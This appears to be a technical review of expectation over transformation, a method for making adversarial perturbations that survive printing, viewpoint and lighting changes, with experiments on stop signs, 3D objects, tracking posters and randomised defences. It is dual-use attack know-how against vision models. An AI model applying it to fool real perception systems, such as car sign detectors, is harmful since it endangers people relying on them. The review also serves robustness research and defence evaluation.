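# Expectation over transformation and the design of adversarial perturbations that survive the physical world

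## From a digital file to a camera image: why ordinary perturbations fail

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, computed to make the model give a wrong output. Most of the research concerns images. A researcher takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and alters its pixel values by amounts a person can barely see, and the network labels it as something else. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu et al., 2019) reproduces the best-known case, an image of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon with high confidence after a faint layer of computed noise was added.

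That result assumes the altered file reaches the network exactly as the researcher computed it. If someone prints the file and photographs the print, the network receives different numbers, and the perturbation often stops working. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises a perturbation for its average effect over many simulated views, is the best-known way to address this problem, and researchers have developed a family of related techniques around it.

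### Computing a perturbation

Classifiers and detectors come up repeatedly. A classifier takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A detector takes an image of a whole scene and returns boxes around the objects it finds, each with a class and a confidence score. An attacker may want the detector to miss an object, mislabel one, or report one that isn't there.

Both kinds learn using a loss, a number $J(X, y)$ that measures how badly the model's output for image $X$ fits the label $y$. For a classifier it is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p(y|X)$, which is small when the model gives the right class a high probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_X J$, has one entry for every colour value of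 every pixel, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. To compute this gradient directly, an attacker needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's architecture and weights. Attackers without it often compute the perturbation on their own model and rely on it also working on the target.

Some limit has to keep the change small. The usual one is a norm limit, most often the $L_\infty$ norm: no colour value may move by more than $\epsilon$. On the ordinary scale from 0 to 255, $\epsilon = 16$ allows a shift of 16 levels, which people see as slight noise if they see it at all. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong answer, a targeted one only when the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, the paper that introduced EOT, write the standard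 targeted problem as

$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \log P(y_t \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p < \epsilon, \;\; x' \in [0,1]^d$$

where $x$ is the original image with its $d$ values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $x'$ is the altered one and $y_t$ is the chosen class. The formula contains a single image and no printer or camera.

In a patch attack, the attacker changes only one region of the scene, for instance with a sticker, but may change it as much as they like. Most physical attacks have used patches or allowed larger changes overall because a camera has to be able to pick up the perturbation, as Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*.

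### What the physical chain does to small changes

Printing is the first step that degrades a perturbation. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They printed the bubbles on a monochrome laser printer, which has no grey toner and imitates grey with patterns of black dots (dithering), and then scanned them. The scans were darker and noisier than the files, and accuracy on unattacked bubbles fell from over 99% to under 90%. If printing disturbs an ordinary image that much, a perturbation that changes pixels by only a few intensity levels is unlikely to survive. Colour printers also cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) adds that they make errors even with the colours they can reproduce.

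Next, the print goes onto a surface. On flat paper the pattern stays a flat grid, but on a mug or a shirt parts of it turn away from the camera, so some columns of pixels bunch together and others drop out of sight. For a flat print, combining rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting approximates a change of viewpoint. The image of a solid object also changes with rotation in depth and perspective.

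Uniform changes in lighting do relatively little harm to adversarial perturbations. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) digitally altered the brightness and contrast of adversarial images. This restored the correct label for fewer than 5% of the images made with two of their three attacks, and fewer than 20% of those made with the third. A uniform change largely preserves the pattern of differences between neighbouring pixels. The test did not include the shadows, glare and colour casts of real light, which vary across a surface.

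Changes in viewpoint and distance do more damage. As the camera moves back, each of its pixels records the average of a larger area of the print. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) consider a two-metre decal on a vehicle roof, 256 pattern elements across, seen from the air. At 5.6 cm of ground per camera pixel, about seven elements fit across one pixel. In their simulations, an attack succeeded if the decal suppressed a segmentation model's labelling of the vehicle. The success rate fell from 69% at altitudes of 19 to 30 metres to under 4% at 50 to 63 metres. It also fell from 29% when the camera looked almost straight down to zero at more than 60 degrees from vertical. Across morning, midday and evening light, the success rate varied only between 11% and 17%.

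A camera's lens blurs the image slightly, and its sensor adds random noise. Most colour sensors also measure only one of the three primary colours at each pixel, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. Further processing corrects colours and removes noise, which can also remove a faint perturbation because it resembles noise. In digital tests by Kurakin and colleagues, blur, noise and JPEG compression disrupted adversarial perturbations far more than changes in brightness did, and could restore the correct label for 80 to 90% of the adversarial images made with iterative attacks.

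JPEG compression saves space by storing fine detail coarsely or not at all. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, found that compression often undid much of the damage from small perturbations but not from larger ones. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) traces the effect mainly to the loss of high-frequency content, or rapid changes from one pixel to the next.

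Last, software crops the object out of the photograph and resizes it to the dimensions the network expects. The crop never lines up exactly with the original pixel grid. People can't see a half-pixel shift, but it blends each pixel's value with its neighbour's.

Most of these stages average nearby values, so a perturbation that depends on exact differences between adjacent pixels should fare badly. Coarse or strong perturbations should fare somewhat better.

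### The printed photographs of 2016

Kurakin and colleagues ran the first systematic test. Their target was Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and they had white-box access to it. They compared three attacks. The one-step "fast" method moves every value by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true}))$$

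The basic iterative method takes many steps of one level each (20 steps when $\epsilon = 16$), recomputing the gradient at each step and clipping the result to within $\epsilon$ of the original. The least-likely-class method iterates in the same way but targets the class that the model considers least probable, so a dog might be classified as an aeroplane. On digital files with $\epsilon = 16$, it was much stronger than the other two methods.

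They printed clean and adversarial images side by side on an office printer at 600 dots per inch, photographed the sheets by hand with a Nexus 5x phone, and used QR codes in the corners to straighten and crop each picture automatically. For each attack and each $\epsilon$ they picked 102 images at random. They made no attempt to help the perturbations survive. Their measure was the destruction rate,

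$$d = \frac{\sum_k C(X^k, y^k)\,\overline{C(X^k_{adv}, y^k)}\,C(T(X^k_{adv}), y^k)}{\sum_k C(X^k, y^k)\,\overline{C(X^k_{adv}, y^k)}}$$

in which $C$ is 1 if the model labels the image correctly and 0 if not, the bar swaps the two, and $T$ stands for printing, photographing and cropping. In words: of the images that the attack had fooled the model on as files, what share does the model get right again as photographs? The results for $\epsilon = 16$, counting only the model's first choice of label, were these.

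| Attack | Accuracy on adversarial files | Accuracy on photos of adversarial prints | Accuracy on photos of clean prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely-class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

Printing reversed the ranking of the attacks. The attack that had fooled the model on 99% of the files lost most of its effect, while the crudest, the one-step method, lost almost none. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the subtler perturbations that iteration finds. Each small step corrects for the ones before it, and the result depends on a precise arrangement of pixel values. Iteration also does not always use the full amount of change allowed. The one-step method changes every pixel by the maximum allowed, which is an inefficient way to attack a digital file but produces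 a perturbation that survives printing well.

A second experiment, limited to adversarial images that the model had misclassified in digital form with at least 80% confidence, supports this. The destruction rate fell to 5.1% for the one-step method, as one would expect, but rose to 60.0% and 87.5% for the iterative methods, perhaps because the extra confidence came from the detail that printing removes.

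The destruction rate makes the attacks look slightly more robust than they are, because it counts an image as surviving whenever the photograph gets any wrong label, even if the label is wrong because the photograph is poor. The error rate on photographs of clean prints is a fairer baseline. The model mislabelled 40% of the least-likely-class photographs but also 29% of the clean ones taken alongside them, so the perturbation accounts for perhaps 11 points of error. For the one-step attack, the difference is 43 points. At $\epsilon = 4$, the least-likely-class attack added one point.

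The paper showed that physical adversarial examples exist under mild conditions (flat paper, indoor light, a camera pointed roughly straight at the page). In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with a newer phone, a colour laser printer and a different classifier, ResNet-50. After an ordinary iterative attack with $\epsilon = 8$, the model classified none of six images correctly from the digital files and three of six correctly from the photographs. Without the attack, it classified five of six correctly in both cases. Six images is a very small sample, but the pattern is the same, and the researchers name printing as the main obstacle.

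### The stop signs of 2017

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested whether perturbations survive changes in distance, as they would have to for a camera on a moving car. They took photographs of stop signs and computed perturbations for 100 of them against YOLO, a widely used detector, and for another 30 against a traffic-sign classifier. They used one-step, iterative and L-BFGS attacks; L-BFGS is an older optimisation method that tends to make smaller changes. They set $\epsilon$ to 51, more than three times the largest value in the previous year's printed tests, so that a failure could not be blamed on too small a perturbation limit. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which for a sheet that size corresponds to seeing a real sign from a few metres away.

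At half a metre the iterative attack worked fairly well. YOLO detected 65% of the clean printed signs and 29% of the perturbed ones. At 1.5 metres it detected 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the perturbed ones, so the attack made hardly any difference. Between the two distances, the destruction rate rose from 32% to 86% for the iterative attack and from 51% to 93% for L-BFGS.

Greater distance did not always weaken the attack, though. Against the traffic-sign classifier, the one-step perturbation had a destruction rate of 70% at half a metre but only 22% at 1.5 metres. Perturbations computed against that classifier were coarser, and Lu and colleagues think the model detected them better from further away. If so, each perturbation works best at a certain distance and weakens when the camera is nearer or further away.

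They also fixed poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running YOLO on two frames a second. The detector was rarely wrong. It labelled one perturbed sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others. In a small laboratory test of viewing angle, with the camera about 20 cm away, YOLO labelled a perturbed sign a toilet from one direction and a stop sign from the rest.

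"NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles" (Lu et al., 2017) concluded that existing attacks work only in carefully chosen situations, and that a self-driving car could simply take a majority vote over the many frames it captures as it approaches a sign.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. YOLO missed 72% of the clean signs at 1.5 metres, so the comparison at that distance rests on about 28 prints. The attack on YOLO also tried to suppress the detector's entire output, including box coordinates, and Lu and colleagues concede that this probably weakened it. More important, none of the attacks was optimised for a range of distances, so their failure at other distances is little evidence that an attack designed for many distances at once would fail. Lu and colleagues leave open whether anyone can construct examples that stay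 adversarial under most viewing conditions, and suggest that if not, the whole subject may be little more than a curiosity.

In October 2017 the same group reported, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, that such signs did not fool detectors. By December three of its members, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), had built physical objects that did, using large perturbations, as described in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reported that a poster fooled YOLO in 72.5% of video frames outdoors, and stickers in 63.5%.

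The difficulty remains. When Shrestha and colleagues printed their decal in 2026 and photographed it on model cars, it fooled a detector in none of the 21 trials within the altitude range they had simulated, although a sample this small cannot rule out the 12% success rate that the simulation predicted. *AdvScene* (2026) still calls robustness to viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing artefacts and sensing noise a central challenge for physical attacks.

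Xu and colleagues sort the remedies into three groups. The attacker can randomise the chain, as EOT does, by optimising one perturbation over many randomly altered copies of the image. The attacker can also limit the perturbation to colours and textures that printing and photography are likely to preserve, or simulate the chain accurately, for instance by training a neural network to predict how an image will look once printed and photographed. Many attacks combine these remedies. According to the paper, each remedy requires a larger perturbation than a purely digital attack does, which makes the result easier for a person to notice.

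## Expectation over transformation: the objective and the algorithm

Athalye and colleagues built EOT from the ordinary single-image attack. They kept its white-box access and small gradient steps but changed the objective those steps increase.

### The objective

The single-image attack maximises $\log P(y_t \mid x')$, the log-probability of the target class. In the physical world the model receives $t(x')$ instead of $x'$, where $t$ stands for whatever happened on the way, such as a rotation, a change of scale or some added noise. The attacker can't know which $t$ will occur, but can write down a transformation distribution $T$: a set of possible changes, with a probability for each. EOT replaces the old objective with its average over that distribution:

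$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\right]$$

Because the objective averages log-probabilities, it heavily penalises a perturbation that fails completely in some views. Suppose two views are equally likely. One perturbation gives the target class a probability of 0.99 in the first view and 0.01 in the second, while another gives it 0.5 in both. The average probability is the same, but the average log-probability is −2.31 for the first perturbation and −0.69 for the second.

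Athalye and colleagues also changed how they measure the size of the perturbation. The single-image attack compares $x'$ with $x$ in the file. EOT compares them after the transformation, and averages:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

The same $t$ acts on both images, so the distance measures how different they look after the transformation, and a rotation adds nothing by itself. This matters most when $x$ is a texture and $t$ renders an object covered in it. People see the rendered object and never the flat texture file, so a change to a part of the surface that rarely faces the camera should add little to the distance.

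Put together, the problem is

$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}[d(t(x'), t(x))] < \epsilon, \;\; x' \in [0,1]^d$$

The limit on expected distance is awkward to enforce. With an $L_\infty$ limit, the attacker can clip each colour value back into range after every step. There is no equally simple operation that brings an image back within an average distance over many rotations and scales. Athalye and colleagues therefore used the Lagrangian form, which turns the limit into a penalty:

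$$\arg\max_{x'} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}[d(t(x'), t(x))] \Big)$$

$\lambda$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes visible change. A higher value gives a fainter perturbation and a weaker attack. The penalty does not limit the perturbation to a maximum size, so the attacker has to choose a $\lambda$, check the result and perhaps try again.

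For $d$ they chose the ordinary Euclidean distance, but in the LAB colour space. The usual red, green and blue values describe how strongly a screen lights each colour, and two equal steps in those values can look quite unequal to a person. LAB describes a colour by its lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. Its designers spaced the values so that equal distances look roughly equally different. With this choice the penalty falls mostly on changes that people would notice, and the final objective becomes

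$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda \,\|LAB(t(x')) - LAB(t(x))\|_2\Big]$$

### The algorithm

Nobody can compute this expectation exactly for a neural network, but the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. The attacker can therefore estimate the gradient from a handful of random views:

1. Choose the target class $y_t$, the distribution $T$ and the penalty $\lambda$, and set $x' = x$.
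2. Sample $n$ transformations $t_1, \dots, t_n$ from $T$.
3. Apply each one to both $x'$ and $x$.
4. Run the classifier on each transformed copy of $x'$, and compute that view's score: the log-probability of the target minus the penalty.
5. Differentiate each score with respect to $x'$, working back through the classifier and then through the transformation.
6. Average the $n$ gradients.
7. Move $x'$ a small step in the direction of the average.
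8. Clip every value of $x'$ to between 0 and 1, then go back to step 2 and sample new transformations.

Step 5 is easy for flat images. Athalye and colleagues used transformations of the form $t(x) = Ax + b$. Each row of the matrix $A$ lists how much each original pixel contributes to one pixel of the transformed copy, and $b$ holds any added brightness and noise. If $g$ is the gradient at the classifier's input, the gradient for the original image is $A^{\top} g$. For example, if a pixel in a rotated copy takes 70% of its value from one original pixel and 30% from that pixel's neighbour, its gradient goes back to the two in the same proportions.

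### A two-view example

In a simple example, an image has only two adjustable values and the distribution has two equally likely views. The gradient of the target score is $(3, 2)$ in view one and $(-2, 2)$ in view two. Raising the second value increases the score in both views, but raising the first increases it in view one and decreases it in view two.

For a small step, the change in score is roughly the dot product of the step and the gradient. An attacker who considers only view one moves along its gradient, $(3, 2)$. A step of length one changes the score by $\sqrt{13} \approx +3.61$ in view one and by $(-6 + 4)/\sqrt{13} \approx -0.55$ in view two. With EOT, the attacker moves along the average gradient, $(0.5, 2)$, whose length is about 2.06. A step of length one then changes the score by about $+2.67$ in view one and $+1.46$ in view two.

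| Unit step along | Change in view one | Change in view two | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 2)$, view one only | +3.61 | −0.55 | +1.53 |
| $(0.5, 2)$, the average | +2.67 | +1.46 | +2.06 |

The attack now makes progress in both views, but it is 26% weaker in view one. Recovering the full 3.61 there would take a step 1.35 times as long. An attack designed only for view two would gain 2.83 in that view, and matching that would take a step 1.94 times as long. Robust perturbations tend to be larger because the gradients largely cancel in directions where the views conflict, so the attacker has to move further in the directions where they agree.

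The average also gives more weight to view one, whose gradient is longer. A worst-case objective, which maximises the score in the least favourable view, would instead lead to a step along $(0, 1)$, which gives +2 in both views. The example illustrates the trade-off but can't be used to predict its size, because a real image for Inception v3 has 268,203 adjustable values and the dot-product rule holds only for small steps.

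### The test on 1,000 images

Athalye and colleagues took the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set and attacked Inception v3, the classifier from the 2016 printing tests. They picked a random target class for each image and used one fixed $\lambda$ throughout. They sampled each transformation parameter uniformly from these ranges:

| Transformation | Range |
|---|---|
| Scale | 0.9 to 1.4 |
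| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° |
| Brightness shift | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.1 |
| Translation | any shift that stays in bounds |

Colour values here run from 0 to 1, so the brightness shift is at most about 13 levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale, while the noise can have a standard deviation of 25 levels. "Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports tests of each perturbed image under 1,000 random transformations, and measures its adversariality, the share of views that the model assigned to the target class.

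The mean adversariality was 96.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points across images. The model gave the correct class in 0.9% of views. For the unaltered images, it gave the correct class in 70.0% of views and the target class in 0.01%. Random transformations alone therefore cannot explain the result, because they caused many errors but almost never led the model to choose the target class.

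This test was digital, though, with no printer or camera, and the test views came from the same ranges as those used to compute the perturbations. It establishes that the optimisation works on new draws from a known distribution. Athalye and colleagues did not run an ordinary attack under the same 1,000 transformations, so we can't tell from this experiment how much EOT added. For the physical test, they used a 3D-printed turtle and baseball.

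A more recent experiment does isolate EOT's contribution, in a different setting. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, altered images through the compressed representation inside an image generator. They computed the attack on one classifier, ResNet-50, and measured how often it fooled a set of nine classifiers. Their version of EOT averaged over four random resizings and crops per step, and raised the average success rate from 96.8% to 98.1%. When they also smoothed the perturbation to make it look better, EOT raised the rate from 82.0% to 90.3%.

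Shaar and colleagues call EOT the main driver of transfer between classifiers. That seems too strong for an attack that reached 96.8% without it, but the eight-point gain for the smoothed perturbation is substantial. EOT also reduced image quality. The smoothed images' score on a standard measure of perceptual difference, where lower is better, rose from 0.204 to 0.237.

### How many views per step

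Sampling a few views gives only an estimate of the average gradient. In the two-view example, an attacker who samples one view per step gets $(3, 2)$ half the time and $(-2, 2)$ the other half. The second component is always right, but the first has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, five times as large. Averaging $n$ independent draws divides that standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so it takes 25 draws to reduce it to the size of the mean.

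Single draws can still work because errors also average out from one step to the next. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, cite a standard result for smooth, convex problems: after $K$ steps, the remaining error is of order

$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient estimate. Averaging $n$ draws replaces $\sigma$ with $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the second term becomes $\sigma/\sqrt{nK}$. That term depends only on the total number of gradients the attacker computes, and the first term depends only on the number of steps. On this account, someone with a fixed amount of computing time should take many steps with few samples each.

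Attacks on neural networks don't meet the conditions of that result, however, and many of them use only the sign of each gradient component. In the two-view example, one draw per step gives the first component a positive sign half the time and a negative sign the other half. Over many steps those moves cancel, and the attacker loses the small gain available in that direction. With ten draws averaged before taking the sign, the result is positive 62% of the time and negative 17%, so the attack makes progress. (The rest of the time the average is exactly zero.)

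The best number of samples per step varies across experiments. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) used ten after finding no significant gain from more. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), five samples were substantially better than one, while ten added little and greatly increased the running time. Yet in *DRIFT* (2025), going from five samples to twenty lowered the target model's accuracy by a further 5.8 points at $\epsilon = 1/255$ and by about 19 points at $\epsilon = 4/255$ and $8/255$. A more accurate estimate of the gradient direction apparently helps the attacker more when larger perturbations are allowed.

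All three comparisons come from digital attacks on models with built-in randomness, so they offer only rough guidance for printed perturbations. Physical attacks often use few samples. For example, *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026), which concerns patches against models that control robots, averages the gradients from eight random patch positions before each update.

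Each sample requires its own forward and backward pass through the model, so ten samples per step take about ten times as much computation as one. A graphics processor can run the samples in parallel if it has enough memory. When Athalye and colleagues extended the method to 3D objects, rendering the views also took a lot of computation. They averaged over batches of 40 rendered views but reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step.

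If the attacker can query the model only a fixed number of times, averaging $M$ outputs per query point reduces the number of updates by a factor of $M$. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested averaging with $M = 5$ and $M = 10$ and found that it helped the attacker even when the total number of queries stayed the same. The extra queries are less of a problem for a physical attack, since the attacker computes the perturbation once and can then print it repeatedly.

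### The difference from a universal perturbation

EOT is easy to confuse with another kind of attack that also optimises an average. A universal perturbation, as Wiyatno and colleagues define it, is a single change that confuses a model on all or most inputs. If $v$ is the perturbation and $J$ the model's loss, the two untargeted objectives are

$$\max_{v} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}\left[J(x + v, y)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{v} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[J(t(x + v), y)\right]$$

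The universal perturbation objective on the left averages over a collection of images $X$, each with its own label $y$, and assumes that every image reaches the model exactly as the attacker left it. The EOT objective on the right averages over the transformations that a single image might undergo before it reaches the model. A universal perturbation might therefore work on thousands of photographs but fail when someone rotates one of them, while an EOT perturbation might survive the rotation but have no effect on any other photograph. Athalye and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that universal perturbations, like ordinary ones, are not inherently robust to transformation.

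An attacker can average over scenes and patch positions at once, and a patch for use in many scenes needs this. In the robot attack, each of the eight draws picks one random position and places the patch there in every image of a batch of four different camera images. The resulting gradient reflects a variety of scenes and positions.

### Testing defences that randomise their input

Some defences apply a random change to every image before the model sees it, similar to the changes a camera introduces, to disrupt any perturbation. These defences can look strong because ordinary attacks do poorly against them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argued that this apparent strength often comes from a poor gradient estimate, because the attacker computes the gradient for one random draw and the defence then makes another. EOT applies directly,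 with the defence's own randomness as $T$. A white-box attacker is better off here than in the physical world, because they know the distribution precisely and don't have to guess how light and distance will vary.

Their clearest result concerns a defence that resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position and pads it with zeros to a width of 331. This allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. The defence's designers had attacked it with a small, fixed set of these patterns, which left Inception v3 with 32.8% accuracy on images it originally classified correctly. They considered an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible.

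Athalye, Carlini and Wagner sampled patterns during the optimisation, without needing to try every one, and reduced the accuracy to 0.0% with $\epsilon = 0.031$, or about eight levels out of 255. They also achieved a targeted success rate of 100%, counting an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. They thought the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set of patterns. A physical attack optimised over a few fixed views could overfit in the same way, which is a good reason to draw new views at every step.

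EOT has since become a normal part of testing randomised defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the attackers averaged gradients over 40 random masks to test a defence that drops random pixels. AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks, has a mode for randomised models that averages over 20 samples. Researchers also still judge success over repeated trials. *Stochastic Security* (2020) put the usual number of samples at 10 to 30, but found that its own defence needed about 150 for a stable result.

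Later tests also showed that a defence may remain fairly accurate under basic EOT and still be weak. Sitawarin and colleagues built a defence from random image transformations and tuned it to be as robust as possible. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, its accuracy was 89.0% without an attack, 70.8% under basic EOT and 6.3% under their improved attack. One change was to average the model's raw class scores across the sampled views before computing the loss, whereas basic EOT computes a separate loss for each view. This reduced the variance of the gradient. They also used an optimiser that combines several running averages of past gradients. On CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, the improved attack made less difference, with accuracy at 33.8% under basic EOT and 29.9% under the improved attack.

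Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, had a similar experience with a defence that reads each image at several noisy resolutions. AutoAttack left it with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A plain iterative attack with 500 steps and no averaging within a step lowered this to 54.0%, probably because so many steps average out some of the randomness. Computing the attack on a simplified copy of the model lowered accuracy to 32.6%, and adding EOT lowered it to 27.5%. With further adjustments, including a different loss and up to 100 samples per step, it fell to 11.3%. They saw no consistent improvement beyond 100 samples. They call EOT "standard", and here it was one of several components that helped.

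Averaging can also be unnecessary. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), EOT was no stronger than the ordinary attack against a randomised model. Averaging changes little if every draw gives nearly the same gradient.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) raises a more basic objection. EOT optimises against the average of all draws, but the defence responds with a single draw that the attacker hasn't seen. In the paper's experiments, the EOT gradient had a correlation of only 0.17 with the gradient for one fixed draw, compared with 0.08 between two different fixed draws. A low score under EOT is therefore not a true worst-case test of the defence. The objection has less force for physical attacks, because the attacker has to commit to one printed pattern before the camera takes its picture and so needs an attack that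 works on unseen draws.

### When EOT fails

Athalye and colleagues name two cases in which EOT cannot produce an adversarial example, one of which is when the limit on the size of the perturbation is too small. This can make any attack fail, but EOT is more likely to fail this way because one perturbation has to work across many views. Athalye and colleagues observed that resisting rotations of up to 30° takes a smaller perturbation than resisting rotation, translation and rescaling together.

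In the second case, the distribution of transformations is too wide. Their example is a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value between 0 and 1. Nothing of the original image remains, so no perturbation, however large, can affect the output. Less extreme distributions can also cause problems. If the gradient in view two of the earlier example were $(-3, -2)$, the average gradient would be zero, and no small step could improve both views.

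Narrowing the distribution of transformations makes the optimisation easier, but EOT offers no guarantee for views outside that distribution. The attacker therefore has to include likely viewing conditions and exclude unlikely ones.

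## Choosing the transformations, and average against worst-case robustness

Ideally, an attacker would sample each viewing condition as often as it occurs. Nobody knows those frequencies for a physical scene, so attackers commonly pick a plausible range for each parameter and sample uniformly within it. Athalye and colleagues describe their ranges for physical objects as a proxy for the true distribution, which they could have captured only by modelling all the physics.

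The ranges also have to cover what the attacker doesn't know. Athalye and colleagues found that colours varied from one 3D print to the next, so during optimisation they scaled each colour channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and overall brightness by a factor between 0.5 and 2. They expected a more accurate printer, or a more detailed model of its colours, to allow a smaller perturbation.

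### What a wider range costs

Athalye and colleagues claim that a wider distribution of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. Their figures seem to show a large effect. The average colour difference per pixel was $5.6 \times 10^{-5}$ for flat images and $5.9 \times 10^{-3}$ for textures on simulated 3D objects, about 105 times as much.

But the two tests differed in other ways too. The flat test used 1,000 photographs and one fixed $\lambda$, the penalty on visible change. The 3D test used ten object models, and for each object and target class the researchers tried four values of $\lambda$ and kept the smallest that gave over 90% adversariality on new views. Choosing the smallest penalty would by itself increase the distance. The 3D attack was also less successful, with a mean adversariality of 83.4%, compared with 96.4% in the flat test. The 3D objects could face in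 any direction, but the ranges listed for them include none of the flat test's noise or brightness shifts, so neither distribution was simply a wider version of the other. The figures fit the claim, but we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from breadth.

For a worst-case goal, the claim always holds. A perturbation that works in every view of a wide set also works in every view of a narrower set inside it, so the narrower set never needs a larger perturbation. For an average, the claim can fail because the added views may be easy. In the two-view example of the previous section, the gradients were $(3, 2)$ and $(-2, 2)$, and a step of length one along their average improved the score by 2.06 on average. If we add a third, equally likely view with gradient $(0, 4)$, the best step of length one improves the average score by 2.69. The attack looks stronger on the wider distribution,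 even though the first two views are no easier than before.

*Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) allows a fairer comparison. The researchers attacked four classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with every perturbation limited to $\epsilon = 0.03$. They first optimised each perturbation for six versions of an image: unaltered, flipped horizontally, flipped vertically, changed in brightness, gamma-corrected (a nonlinear brightness change) and cropped. They then repeated the attack with a seventh version, rotated by 30°. The size limit stayed the same, so any loss from covering an extra transformation should appear as a weaker attack on the original six versions.

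With ordinary averaging, the models' accuracy on those six versions rose in 23 of 24 comparisons, but only by about 0.3 percentage points on average, so adding a single rotation weakened the attack very slightly.

### Which variables to randomise

How much randomisation hinders attackers also depends on which variable they randomise. Wiyatno and Xu (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*, varied the variables separately. They designed posters to make GOTURN lose track of a person walking past. GOTURN is a neural network that follows a person through a video by predicting where the box around them has moved from one frame to the next.

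They optimised the posters in simulated scenes, drawing 20 random scenes per step for 1,000 steps, and averaged the results over ten runs. They measured the attack's strength by how much the overlap between the predicted and true boxes dropped, compared with an ordinary poster. At a drop of around 0.2, the tracker's predictions got worse but recovered once the person had passed the poster. Above 0.4, the tracker consistently lost the person.

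| Variable | Change | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Background | One or four scenes instead of two | Little difference |
| Person or robot being followed | One or five models instead of two | Little difference |
| Light | White and constant | Little difference |
| Light | Stronger colours, and brightness down to zero | Much slower progress |
| Camera position | Wider angles, and 5.5 to 16.5 m back instead of 6 to 11 m | More steps needed |
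| Position of the person | Fixed at the centre of the poster | Faster progress and a stronger attack |
| Poster size | Halved | Attack failed |

Slower progress means more computing time. In a separate test, the attack's strength depended mainly on the total number of scenes it had processed, whether in large or small batches.

Most surprisingly, the attack did better when it was optimised only with the person standing still in the middle, even though the person walked from one side of the poster to the other in the test sequences. Wiyatno and Xu suggest that the area around a stationary person received consistent updates, so an effective pattern formed there sooner. A narrower distribution can evidently produce a stronger attack even under more varied conditions, at least when the number of steps is limited. They conclude that randomising every aspect of the scene is unnecessary.

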